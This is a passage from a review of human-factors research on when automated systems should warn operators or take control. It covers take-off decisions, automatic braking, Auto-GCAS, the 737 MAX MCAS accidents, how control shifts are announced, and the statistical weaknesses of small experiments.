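0.3 × (1 − r) × 100.

| Probability of a response in time | Cost of warning first | Cost of acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 3.5 |

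Warning and acting are equally good choices when r, the share of people who respond in time, is about 88%. If 95% of people respond in time when they have five seconds, but only 60% do when they have two, the machine should warn in the first case and act in the second, even though the sensor is no better in the second case and the hazard is no more likely to be real.

The example leaves out several reasons not to act. The machine's action may prevent only nine out of ten real crashes. The expected harm from acting is then 6.5, and the expected harm from warning is lower if at least 79% of people respond in time. A needless intervention may also do more harm than the example assumes. If that harm is 20, perhaps because another car hits the braking car from behind, the expected harm from acting is 14, and the expected harm from warning first is lower even if only 60% of people respond in time.

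People may also rely on the machine to rescue them. Drivers in Cabrall's study looked away from the road more when they knew the car would take over. If this reliance doubled the number of alarms, it would also double the total harm from the machine taking control.

### An engine alarm on the runway

Inagaki's best-known analysis concerns a pilot who gets an engine alarm during take-off. Whether to stop or continue depends on a speed called V1. This is the highest speed at which the pilot can begin braking and still stop on the runway, and the lowest at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and reach a height of 35 feet by the end of the runway. The standard rule is therefore to stop if an engine fails below V1 and to continue if it fails above it. In a worked example in BCA's *Rejected Takeoff Authority* (2019), an article for business pilots, braking two seconds after V1 adds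 500 feet to the distance needed.

Inagaki's chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua (1999), *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, gives the figures of the time for rejected take-offs. Pilots rejected about one take-off in 3,000, and one in 1,000 of those rejections ended in an overrun accident or incident. That is about one overrun in every three million take-offs. In 58% of these overruns, the pilot had rejected the take-off above V1. Pilots could have avoided 80% of the overruns by continuing the take-off or using the correct stopping technique.

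The analysis compares the expected cost of leaving the decision to the pilot with that of leaving it to an automatic system, once an alarm has sounded. It makes these assumptions:

- The alarm can be false.
- The pilot needs time to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and act.
- The pilot can mistake a true alarm for a false one, or the reverse.
- A pilot who can't tell either trusts the alarm and assumes the engine has failed, or distrusts it and assumes the engine is working.
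- The cost of a wrong or late decision depends on the situation.

The best choice changes as the aircraft speeds up:

| When the alarm sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when only the machine could start stopping in time | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1, when neither could start stopping in time | The machine |

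When the aircraft is far below V1, plenty of runway is left, so the pilot's delay does little harm, and the chance that the pilot will recognise a false alarm probably matters more than the machine's faster reaction. Closer to V1, a pilot who distrusts doubtful alarms does better than one who trusts them, because continuing is usually safer than stopping late.

In the last row, the right decision is to continue. The engine failed before V1, when the rule is to stop, so the pilot may not realise that it is now too late to stop. Giving the machine authority here means letting it continue the take-off. Inagaki rules out automatic braking in this case, arguing that no pilot would accept a machine that rejected a take-off the pilot was trying to continue.

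Inagaki concluded from a mathematical proof in 2000 that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot. The proof only establishes which choice is better under the model's assumptions. It doesn't measure how often real pilots hesitate or real sensors fail.

A better display would also weaken the case for machine authority. The pilot has to work out whether an "Engine Failure" message means "stop" or "go", which can change from one moment to the next. In the model, a pilot who sees "Go" does as well as the machine in the last row of the table, although the comparison in the row above still depends on the circumstances. An experiment by Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, confirmed that "Go" or "Abort" was more effective than "Engine Failure". But "Abort" can be right when it appears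 and wrong a second later. In another experiment that year, the same researchers found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as letting authority pass between the pilot and the machine.

### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

Inagaki and Sheridan later applied the same approach to cars. In their first case, the vehicle ahead brakes sharply and the driver does not react. The computer has to detect both the danger and the driver's inaction, and it can get either wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability of preventing the accident is

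- with a warning: P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction) × P(driver responds)
- with automatic braking: P(detects danger) × P(detects inaction).

If the three probabilities were 95%, 99% and 80%, a warning would prevent 75% of these accidents and automatic braking 94%. Automatic braking can never do worse in this model, because the two formulas differ only by the probability that the driver responds, which can't exceed 100%. But this result assumes that the brakes work whenever the computer applies them and that braking then prevents the accident.

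False alarms are equally likely with both designs, but braking needlessly is more dangerous than a needless warning. False alarms could also be common, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 of the moments when the driver isn't braking is dangerous, and the computer mistakes one in 100 of the safe ones for danger. It would then brake needlessly about ten times for every time it braked for a real danger. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Automatic brakes can wait longer than a warning can, because they don't need to leave the driver time to react.

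Their second case is a driver about to move into the path of a faster car. The computer can sound a warning, stiffen the steering wheel so that the driver has to push harder ("soft protection"), or temporarily ignore the driver's steering ("hard protection"). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but if the computer is wrong, it blocks a safe lane change that the driver could still force through under soft protection. Errors are also more likely than in the braking case, because a car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake but has to infer a planned lane change from signs such as frequent glances at the side mirror.

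### How people did, and how they felt about it

*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared an audible warning with automatic safety action in a driving simulator. Another account of the experiment also mentions a condition without support. Both kinds of support were effective, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe. According to Inagaki and Sheridan, this happened when drivers disregarded the warnings.

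Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection against a lane change, even though it prevented accidents better than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer made no mistakes in these experiments, so drivers never experienced a needless emergency stop. They might stop accepting automatic braking if they experienced many.

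In an experiment by Inagaki, Moray and Itoh, the computer did make mistakes. Thirty computer science students ran a simulated central heating system, controlling the temperature by hand and dealing with leaks and broken pipes. They had to send a repair crew to a leak but shut the plant down if a pipe broke. The computer's messages about which had happened were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. Every student worked in two modes. The computer gave warnings and advice in both, but in one it could also send the crew or shut the plant down without an instruction.

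Students had more accidents, such as a flooded floor or a pump running dry, when the computer could only advise (p = .002). But students were needed to prevent unnecessary shutdowns, which became more common as the messages became less reliable. People managed small faults more efficiently, especially when the messages were reliable, but less water was lost in severe faults when the computer could act on its own. Inagaki's chapter reports significance tests but not the number of accidents, so it is hard to judge how large the safety benefit was. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh studied fault management under time pressure again in a 2000 article on trust and self-confidence.

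The team also concluded that a design was needed between one that gives the operator a veto and one that acts first and explains afterwards. The computer would announce what it was about to do and then do it. The operator could not stop the action but would at least not be surprised by it.

Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, found that people lost trust in this kind of automation when it made a mistake, but also when they disagreed with it and it was right. When it acted without letting them intervene, their trust held steady if it was completely reliable and tended to fall if it was highly reliable but imperfect. Since real systems are imperfect, designers should expect some loss of trust even in a system that is nearly always right.

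Conflict over control can also affect how people think. *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) reports an experiment in which a conflict between operator and machine led the operator to persist with the same behaviour and focus too narrowly. A machine that takes control to make up for someone's limited attention could therefore leave that person less able to understand what it is doing.

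### A rescue system for fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, stops fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. As Inagaki describes it, the system first tells the pilot to pull up. If the pilot pulls up aggressively, the system does nothing more, but if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and carries out the manoeuvre itself.

The US Air Force began fielding Auto-GCAS on the F-16 in 2014 and has credited it with saving several pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness in hard turns. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, so the argument for automatic action is strongest in this situation.

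NASA, which helped to test Auto-GCAS, lists the system's design priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because a system that often interrupted deliberate low flying would be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. Auto-GCAS therefore acts very late. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up into a climb. The maneuver takes a few seconds, and the pilot can override it.

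### A false reading on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but the original MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on Lion Air Flight 610 gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded in its 2019 report that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the sensor. On 10 March 2019, MCAS acted on another false reading during Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

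The pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut power to the motor that moved the tail. Boeing had assumed that crews would recognise the problem and respond correctly. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this response had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew of Flight 302 used the switches but then could not adjust the tail by hand.

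MCAS also lacked the justification that Auto-GCAS has, which is that the pilot has no time to respond. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle as required at high nose angles. The US Federal Aviation Administration required changes to address the main faults before it let the aircraft fly again in 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the nose gets too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling back on the control column.

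### Conditions for acting first

The more harm a wrong action can do, the more reliable the sensors must be. In the earlier example, a needless intervention was a nuisance. If it could be as deadly as the hazard, and 60% of people would respond to a warning in time, acting without asking would be better than warning only if more than 71% of alarms were real. If 95% would respond, more than 95% of alarms would have to be real. It also helps to compare independent sensors, and to keep the function off when they disagree if the operator can manage without it.

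A mistaken action is also easier to accept if it ends by itself and leaves the operator in a safe position. An unnecessary Auto-GCAS pull-up usually takes the aircraft off its intended height and uses up some time. By contrast, the original MCAS could activate repeatedly close to the ground, and each activation could add to the effect of the one before.

An override needs to work under the conditions in which someone would use it, including at high speed and with several alarms sounding. In *Aerospace America*, the aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett objects more broadly to automation that "grabs the controls" while people just watch. Soft protection partly meets this objection because the driver and the car share the steering. But people who can overrule a machine may do so even when it is right, as the crew did over Germany. Requiring extra force or a separate switch at least makes the override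 deliberate.

Sometimes a machine can act without opposing the operator. Before the 1995 crash near Cali, the pilots responded to a terrain warning by pulling up and applying maximum thrust, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. Pilots would have little reason to want maximum thrust and speed brakes together, so the machine would have been helping them do what they were already trying to do.

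Responsibility is harder to settle. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a car that brakes or refuses to steer on its own. Inagaki proposes that a machine may take life-saving action without an instruction if the operator agreed to such actions beforehand. This suits fighter pilots, who train with the system and know when it will act, but it is less convincing for private drivers, who may never have read how their car's emergency functions work.

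The first 737 MAX crews could not approve MCAS's actions in advance, because Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manual. When a machine acts on its own, much of the responsibility should fall on the people who chose its sensors, set its thresholds and decided what to tell its users. Holding them to account can be difficult. In a 2021 agreement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

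## How should a system announce a change of control?

When MCAS began moving the tail of a 737 MAX, no message in the cockpit identified it. An announcement can prevent this kind of surprise, but it also takes attention, often when the operator has little to spare.

Researchers study this problem under the name "automation etiquette". *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System* (Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, 2012) describes etiquette as behaviour that people understand and consider right for the situation, which is not always the same as politeness. A system should not interrupt a pilot during landing with a baseball score, but it should interrupt to report that the landing gear has failed. For a control shift, etiquette covers whether, when and how insistently the system interrupts, and whether it gives a reason. Some experiments change only the wording, which is a separate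 matter.

### Good etiquette and unreliable advice

*Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems* (2004) reports the best-known experiment, by Parasuraman and Miller, who also developed Playbook. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, diagnosed engine faults in a flight simulation with automated advice that was right either 80% or 60% of the time. With good etiquette, the system gave notice before offering advice and let people finish one step before suggesting the next. With poor etiquette, it interrupted without notice and urged people on before they had finished.

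Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin found in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* that people performed better when the system had good etiquette. When its advice was right 60% of the time, they performed nearly as well as people using a system with poor etiquette that was right 80% of the time. Trust followed a similar pattern.

This doesn't mean that good etiquette can replace reliability. Someone who always followed the weaker advice would be right 60% of the time, however well the system timed it. To be right 80% of the time, a person would have to reject half of the bad advice and find the correct answer without help. Any gain therefore had to come from people's own diagnosis, and the most likely reason is that fewer interruptions left them more attention for it. The study also had only 16 people, so results that "nearly matched" could still reflect a sizeable difference.

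*Could you be a little nicer?* identifies the breach of etiquette as repeated interruption, though later accounts often describe the two versions as "polite" and "rude". The distinction matters for the follow-up studies because a rude message at a convenient moment may do less harm than a courteous one in the middle of a task.

Guyton (2021), in *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust*, varied tone while keeping timing almost constant. The analysis covered 204 students, who matched taxis with customers or friendly military units with enemy ones. An automated aid suggested pairs and was right 80% or 60% of the time. After each answer, students received either encouraging or harsh feedback. In the harsh version of the taxi task, students who answered wrong could be told that they had cost the company the fare.

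In the taxi task, students with harsh feedback chose the right pair 68.9% of the time, compared with 64.3% for students with encouraging feedback. In the military task, tone made no difference. The taxi result is weaker than it looks, because the analysis treated each student's four blocks of trials as if they came from different students. The harsh version also printed errors in red with exclamation marks, while the encouraging version emphasised successes, so students may have learned more from having their errors pointed out than from the rudeness.

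Across the whole experiment, tone affected answers to only one of the four trust questions, which asked how confident students were that they could do the task without the aid. That question measures self-confidence rather than trust in the machine. Accordingly, the title of the published version, CATLab's *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance, workload, automation reliance* (2024), includes the phrase "user confidence".

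### Holding back the less urgent messages

Dorneich and colleagues tested a system that timed interruptions according to the user's workload. Eight men without military experience each played a platoon leader who had to keep track of radio messages while walking around a field. Sensors on the head and chest estimated their workload from brain and heart activity. When workload was high, the system turned low-priority radio messages into text on a handheld computer and played a louder tone before high-priority ones.

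In the busy condition, participants received 8.7 messages a minute. With the system available, they kept more accurate counts of the soldiers and civilians reported to them (p = .02) and more often sent the correct squad forward (p = .01). They also responded to urgent arithmetic problems in 3.8 seconds instead of 8.6, although this difference was not significant.

The drawback was that participants left the messages the system had set aside unread, even though they were available the whole time. Participants answered 30% of questions about those messages correctly without the system and none correctly with it (p = .04). The result comes from only five people, who answered three questions each, but it suggests that people might also miss a control-shift notice that appeared as quiet text during a busy period.

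The system used a louder tone and left fewer messages to listen to, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the improvement. Also, sorting messages was the only task for which the system changed who did the work.

The rule for switching the system off is also useful for control shifts. The system stayed on after workload fell, until the participant had read the waiting messages and pressed a button to confirm having done so. Without this rule, someone might have heard a new message by radio before reading the earlier one that explained it. The button also kept the system from switching on and off with every change in workload.

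### Icons and sounds for control shifts

In *Investigation of multi-modal interface features for adaptive automation of a human-robot system*, Kaber, Wright and Sheik-Nainar (2006) directly tested announcements of control shifts. Thirty-two people operated a simulated underwater robot that disposed of mines. Control passed between the person and the computer on a fixed schedule, at points where the researchers expected workload to change. Each shift came with an icon, a distinctive sound, both or neither.

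People generally performed better with cues than without them. An icon and a sound together supported situation awareness better than either one alone, probably because people who missed one cue could still catch the other. But even with both, awareness dropped for a while after control changed. People knew that a shift had happened but still needed time to adjust to their new role. Workload similarly stayed high after the transitions in Rowan's experiments.

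Performance was also better when the computer controlled the robot throughout and the person only monitored it. Good cues reduced the performance loss from shifting control in this task but did not make shifting the best arrangement.

### The parts of an announcement

A complete announcement has five parts. Here is how a drone system might announce that it will take over image analysis:

| Part | Example |
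|---|---|
| Advance notice | A tone and a ten-second countdown |
| What changes | "Image analysis will become automatic. You keep the routes." |
| Why | "Six images are waiting." |
| How to refuse | "Press Hold to keep it manual." |
| Confirmation | "Image analysis: automatic", displayed until the next change |

The evidence for advance notice is good, although it doesn't establish how long the notice should be. In the engine-diagnosis experiment, the better version gave notice but was also more patient, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of notice. In Cabrall's driving experiment, the larger steering errors after the shorter warning could also have come from looking away from the road. In a 2017 simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 drivers with no deadline took from about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control after a request. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that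 keep their own lane on motorways, normally requires the car to wait at least ten seconds for the driver before it begins to stop by itself, and the request must become more insistent within the first four seconds. Some drivers in the simulator experiment would have missed the ten-second limit, though a more insistent request might have hurried them.

Whether a system should also let people choose when to respond to a notice depends on urgency. In 1999, McFarlane compared four ways to interrupt people and found that they generally performed best when the computer announced an interruption and let them decide when to deal with it, except when it needed a very prompt response.

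The most important part of the announcement is probably the description of what changes, which should include the operator's new job as well as the name of the mode. "You control the speed" would have been more useful to the crew of Indian Airlines Flight 605 than "open descent". Inagaki's take-off experiments also support this, since "Go" or "Abort" worked better than "Engine Failure".

The evidence for giving a reason is more indirect. Miller's drone experiment suggests that a shift surprises people less when they can make sense of its cause. People can gain that understanding before the work starts. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments in which trust fell temporarily after an automated car asked the driver to take over or malfunctioned. Drivers who had received fuller information about the system beforehand showed no such drop after a malfunction.

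There is hardly any evidence on whether an announcement should explain how to refuse the shift. The Army study varied whether aviators could decline a handover, but not whether the message explained how. The argument for including instructions is practical, since an operator with ten seconds to veto a shift should not lose three of them looking for the switch.

Confirmation has more support from practice than from experiments. Pilots who hand over the controls say so aloud, and the other pilot repeats it, so that neither is left thinking the other is flying. An automatic system can lack this exchange. In December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were busy with a faulty landing-gear light near Miami when the autopilot stopped holding the aircraft's altitude, probably because someone had pushed against the control column. A brief chime sounded as the aircraft descended, but nobody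 reacted to it. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades, killing 101 people. Feigh and colleagues note that researchers have studied how adaptations end less than how they begin, even though unexpected autopilot disconnections have caused accidents.

A single sound is easy to miss, so the display should keep showing who has the task. If the operator is taking over, the system should also look for a sign that they have done so, such as hands on the wheel, because someone can press "OK" without taking control.

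### How much to explain

Every part of the announcement takes time to read or hear. Suppose a system makes 20 control shifts an hour, two of them wrong, and each reason takes 3 seconds to read. The operator then spends a minute an hour reading reasons. If the reasons reveal one of the two mistakes, the operator prevents one bad shift an hour. That is worth the time if a bad shift could damage an aircraft, but not if it only assigns the wrong gauge to the machine for a few seconds.

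The timing makes this tradeoff worse, because a workload trigger produces its announcements when the operator is busiest. The minute they take is split into twenty interruptions. The Army study doesn't establish how harmful these interruptions are, because its results on the visible workload panel are contradictory.

A good compromise is to teach the usual reasons in training, announce a routine shift in a few words, and add a reason only when the shift departs from the usual pattern. The full explanation can go in a log for the operator to read later. Showing reasons only on request would also save time, since people often do without them, as Tatasciore's students did. But it is less safe, because operators ask for a reason when something looks odd, and the most dangerous shifts can look normal, like the conflicts that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed.

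The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an experimental US Army helicopter system, gave very short explanations. A small display named the tasks the software inferred the crew was doing, and pilots could correct it with a button. The system's designers reported better performance and acceptance with the display. The task name was enough to show the crew when the software was wrong about the situation, which was the part of its reasoning they could best check.

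### Can polite wording earn too much trust?

If people trusted considerate advice that was right 60% of the time about as much as inconsiderate advice that was right 80% of the time, at least one group's trust did not match the system's reliability. When a system announces a control shift, a considerate message could persuade the operator to accept a bad handover.

Pak and colleagues found no sign of this with a simulated chatbot. Students answered 30 difficult quiz questions, and the chatbot gave a false answer to nine of them. Its tone was neutral for 68 students, and it added polite phrases for the other 52. Politeness did not significantly change the students' trust, and those with the polite chatbot accepted fewer false answers. The published acceptance rates are 20% for the polite chatbot and 25% for the neutral one. These appear to be shares of all 30 questions, since the groups could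 hardly have scored 69% and 68% on the quiz otherwise. As shares of the nine false answers, the rates are about 67% and 83%, so both groups accepted most of the false answers.

The polite group also reported more mental demand, so they may have read more carefully. However, another chatbot had rewritten the answers to make them polite, and some of the results were odd. One false answer about an architect ended by recommending "polite further inquiry", which could have made readers suspicious. The experiment is reassuring about a few courteous phrases, but it provides little evidence about a system that is smooth and considerate in every way.

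Adjusting etiquette to the situation could address the worry about trust. Airliners already suppress minor warnings during take-off and landing, and Dorneich's system played its louder tone only for important messages. In *Affect-Aware Adaptive Tutoring Based on Human–Automation Etiquette Strategies*, Yang and Dorneich (2018) adjusted the style of a computer tutor's feedback to the student's state. Guyton reports that this improved motivation, confidence, satisfaction and performance. But neither system adjusted its style to its own reliability, as it would need to do to protect against undeserved trust. Jelínek's (2025) goal in *Six Guidelines for Trustworthy, Ethical and Responsible Automation Design* is for people to judge accurately how far a system deserves their trust.

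Operators learn what to expect from a system, and Feigh and colleagues warn that changing how it interacts with them can be disruptive. Changes in announcement style therefore have to follow a rule that operators can learn. Urgency and certainty also need separate signals, because a system may detect an emergency with low confidence or a trivial problem with high confidence. If a loud tone always means that time is short, the words can indicate the system's confidence. "Possible obstacle, braking" takes only slightly longer to hear than "Obstacle, braking", but only the first prompts the driver to check.

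## How much weight can these experiments bear?

Most of the advice about who should start a control shift, and how the system should announce it, comes from small experiments. The AutoCAMS comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation had 12 people per group, and Bailey's experiments had 18. Groups this small reveal only large differences, and each result also depends on the particular trigger and switch the team built.

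### What a small experiment can detect

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a real difference. It depends on the number of people and on the size of the difference, which researchers usually measure in standard deviations. In Bailey's workload ratings, one standard deviation was about 15 points on the NASA-TLX.

If two separate groups have n people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about √(2/n) standard deviations. The difference has to be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the usual 5% level. To have an 80% chance of getting that far, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The smallest difference d that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore about

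d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n) = 2.8 × √(2/n).

For 18 people per group, this gives 0.93. The exact figure is 0.96, because a small sample also gives an uncertain estimate of the standard deviation.

| People per group | Difference with an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 | Smallest observed difference that is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.20 | 22% | 0.85 |
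| 18 | 0.96 | 31% | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.35 |

An experiment with 18 people per group would fail to detect a difference of 0.5 standard deviations, usually considered medium, about seven times in ten. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence that two arrangements work equally well. Even if two AutoCAMS groups had had identical average scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would have extended 0.85 standard deviations in each direction, wide enough to include a large advantage for either arrangement.

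Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the differences they find. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations and each group has 18 people, only an observed difference of 0.68 or more is significant, so every significant result in the right direction overestimates the true difference. On average, those results would be about 0.9. Bailey's EEG and space-bar students were in separate experiments, which already makes them harder to compare, and the workload gap between them may also be inflated in this way. The gearbox experiment had six people with the adaptive robot and ten with the static one, so an ordinary t-test would find a difference significant only if it was above 1.1.

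Experiments in which everyone tries every arrangement can detect smaller differences, because each person serves as their own comparison. With 24 people, as in the steering experiment, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.6 standard deviations if a person's scores under two arrangements correlate at 0.5, and less if they correlate more strongly. But habits from one arrangement can carry over to the next.

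### One trigger against one switch

The other main problem is that a poor trigger or a clumsy switch can determine the result. More participants would only give a more precise estimate of the difference between the particular trigger and switch tested.

Montgomery's first experiment shows how much the trigger can matter, because the same 17 students worked with four versions of it as well as switching for themselves. Two versions responded only to the water levels in the reservoirs. The other two also responded to missed gauge events and slow reactions. The second column of scores includes Montgomery's estimated credit for gauges that the computer reset:

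| Who started and ended the automation | What the trigger measured | Points | Points with credit for automatic resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student did both | – | 1,714 | 1,872 |
| The system started it, the student ended it | Reservoirs | 1,570 | 1,933 |
| The system started it, the student ended it | All three tasks | 1,367 | 1,869 |
| The system did both | Reservoirs | 1,633 | 1,777 |
| The system did both | All three tasks | 1,544 | 1,944 |

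Students who did all the switching themselves scored highest under the original scoring rule, though only their lead over the lowest-scoring version was significant. With credit for automatic resets, their average falls between those of the two fully system-controlled versions, which differed significantly from each other (p < .01). An experiment with only one of those versions could have shown a small advantage for either the system or the student, depending on which version it used.

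In the second experiment, Montgomery compared a trigger that acted as soon as performance crossed a threshold with one that acted only if performance kept getting worse for two more screen updates. Students averaged 1,577 points with the delayed trigger and 1,377 with the immediate one (p = .002). Most of that difference came from the scoring rule, because the delayed trigger left students in control of the gauges for longer. The difference was no longer significant when automatic resets also counted toward the score.

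A good trigger is also hard to identify. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) used data from three process-control experiments, with 10, 38 and 40 people, to compare ways of using performance to detect when an operator needs help. They varied which task the trigger measured, what it treated as normal performance, and how large a deviation it required. None of the versions was convincingly effective. They were generally better at avoiding misses, in which an operator who needs help doesn't get it, than false alarms. The team concluded that an effective performance trigger may be difficult to design for very complex work.

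A decade after the first Air Force test of the idea, Calhoun (2021), in *Performance-Based Adaptive Automation*, was still examining how many types of task and which response times should trigger a change in the level of automation. This is another reason to suspect that the trigger, rather than the system's initiative, caused the strain in the earlier AutoCAMS experiment.

Researchers have put less work into the operator's side of the comparison. They could give people a quick switch in one condition and a slow one in another, and measure how much of the extra workload disappears with the quick one. Kirlik's autopilot model suggests that much of it could, but that prediction still needs an experimental test.

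### Does the help fit the operator, or does any change help?

In the Air Force drone studies, image-analysis automation that changed level in response to performance twice beat automation at a fixed level, but any change of level might have had the same effect.

In the 24-person follow-up, Ruff and colleagues found no significant difference between performance-triggered and timed changes. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment had only a 22% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit of good timing, so the result doesn't rule out either explanation.

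The trigger was a rather crude measure of performance. According to Miller, it measured only how quickly participants finished five types of task. One participant reported rushing through a health-check task because it was easier than analysing images. This raised the participant's measured performance, so the automation stayed at a low level while the other tasks suffered. Ruff and Calhoun also report that the number and timing of the changes varied considerably, both between people and within the same person's trials. The "performance-triggered" group therefore received many different treatments.

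Yoking each person in the second group to a partner whose performance had triggered the changes would remove much of this uncertainty. There are three informative outcomes:

- If the partners whose performance triggered the changes do better, timing matters.
- If both groups do equally well and better than people with a fixed level, the benefit probably comes from change itself or from the average amount of automation.
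- If neither group beats the fixed level, something else caused the earlier successes.

The first outcome would still need careful interpretation, because a yoked participant can lose help in the middle of a crisis when the partner was having a quiet moment. The difference between the groups might then reflect harm from badly timed help rather than benefit from well-timed help. A third group with a constant level of automation, equal to the average of the other two, would help distinguish these effects.

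*Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation* (Prinzel, Pope and colleagues, 2001) came close to this design with 36 people. A third of them had a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control according to their own EEG. Another third were each given the same switches as someone in the first group, and the rest had a random sequence modelled on those switches. The first group tracked more accurately and reported less workload than either of the others. Their brains also responded more strongly to tones in a listening task, and researchers often treat a stronger response as a sign of spare attention.

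Prinzel's experiment is the best evidence that matching control shifts to the operator's own state matters. It seems to conflict with Bailey's, where students whose own EEG controlled the automation did not differ significantly from their yoked partners. The two results may still be compatible. Bailey's groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and with only 12 people per group, Prinzel's differences had to be large to reach significance, so they are probably overestimates. Bailey's students also had to manage fuel and gauges, so tracking was a smaller part of their work than it was for Prinzel's participants.

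*Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2017) supports Prinzel's finding. A robot aid that followed a model of each person's physiological response to workload improved performance more than an aid that the system simply imposed. As in the drone studies, what this result means depends on whether both groups had help equally often and for the same length of time.

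### Who took part, and what they could lose

A large share of the participants are students, and not always typical ones. Montgomery tested 20 people and kept the 17 who reacted fast enough and finished with a positive score. Results from such a group may not apply to people who find the tasks overwhelming, the people adaptive automation is supposed to help.

Miller's participants were young lieutenants and local students, who were not required to be drone operators. Miller also acknowledges that control stations for one person supervising several drones were not yet in use. Nobody could check whether the simulated workload was realistic, and recruiting working operators would not have solved this, because their job was different.

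The sessions are also short. Montgomery suggests that monitoring periods of under ten minutes were too brief for attention to fade, which could explain why returning work to an underloaded student had little benefit. In the experiment with 40-minute automated periods, monitoring did get worse, and a period of manual work restored it. A ten-minute comparison leaves out this benefit, which is one of the main reasons for adaptive automation.

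People also differ widely in how much they use automation when they control it. Montgomery's students left it on for an average of 19 screen updates per period. The standard error implies a standard deviation of about 30, so a few students must have used it heavily while many hardly used it. The group's average performance is therefore a poor guide to how the automation affects someone who uses it.

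The automation's reliability in these experiments is usually artificial. Experimenters need failures within an hour, so they set the automation to miss a tenth or a third of the events. Participants who have just seen several failures will watch for more, whereas an operator in the real world might go months without one and stop checking. Ruff and Calhoun found a hint of this when participants with highly automated routing missed an error that followed a series of correct routes. By contrast, the automation in Cabrall's study never failed.

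Finally, participants in these experiments faced no lasting consequences for their decisions. Montgomery's students lost 250 points for an emergency shutdown, but they earned the minimum wage regardless. An operator at a real plant may have to explain a shutdown to a supervisor. The operator may therefore keep control of a task that a student would happily hand over, or hand it over to avoid blame. Lasting effects on skill are just as uncertain. *Teaming with Technology*, Jessica Johnson's 2025 meta-analysis, reports that none of the studies it covers measured long-term skill retention. Only two had people do the task by hand afterwards, and one of those suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

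### Many measures, few of them in agreement

An experiment may record tracking error, reaction times, several workload ratings, awareness and trust. If there is no real difference on any of ten independent measures, the chance that at least one will look significant is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

Measures from the same person are usually related, which lowers this figure somewhat, but the problem remains. Chance often produces results like the Army study's single significant trust measure, with p = .049. A stricter threshold, such as the .005 used in Cabrall's study, helps, but with 18 people per group it cuts the chance of detecting a medium difference from 31% to about 8%. It is better to choose one or two main measures before the experiment starts.

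Different measures can favour different arrangements. In Montgomery's first experiment, students caught more gauge events when the system started the automation, but they also made more mode errors, pressing gauge keys while the computer was handling the gauges. These errors occurred on 1.4% of automated updates when students did all the switching, 6.1% when the system started the automation, and 9.4% when it also ended it. A designer would therefore prefer the system to take the initiative only if catching gauge events mattered more than avoiding mode errors.

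Workload, situation awareness and performance don't reliably improve together either. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports that automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

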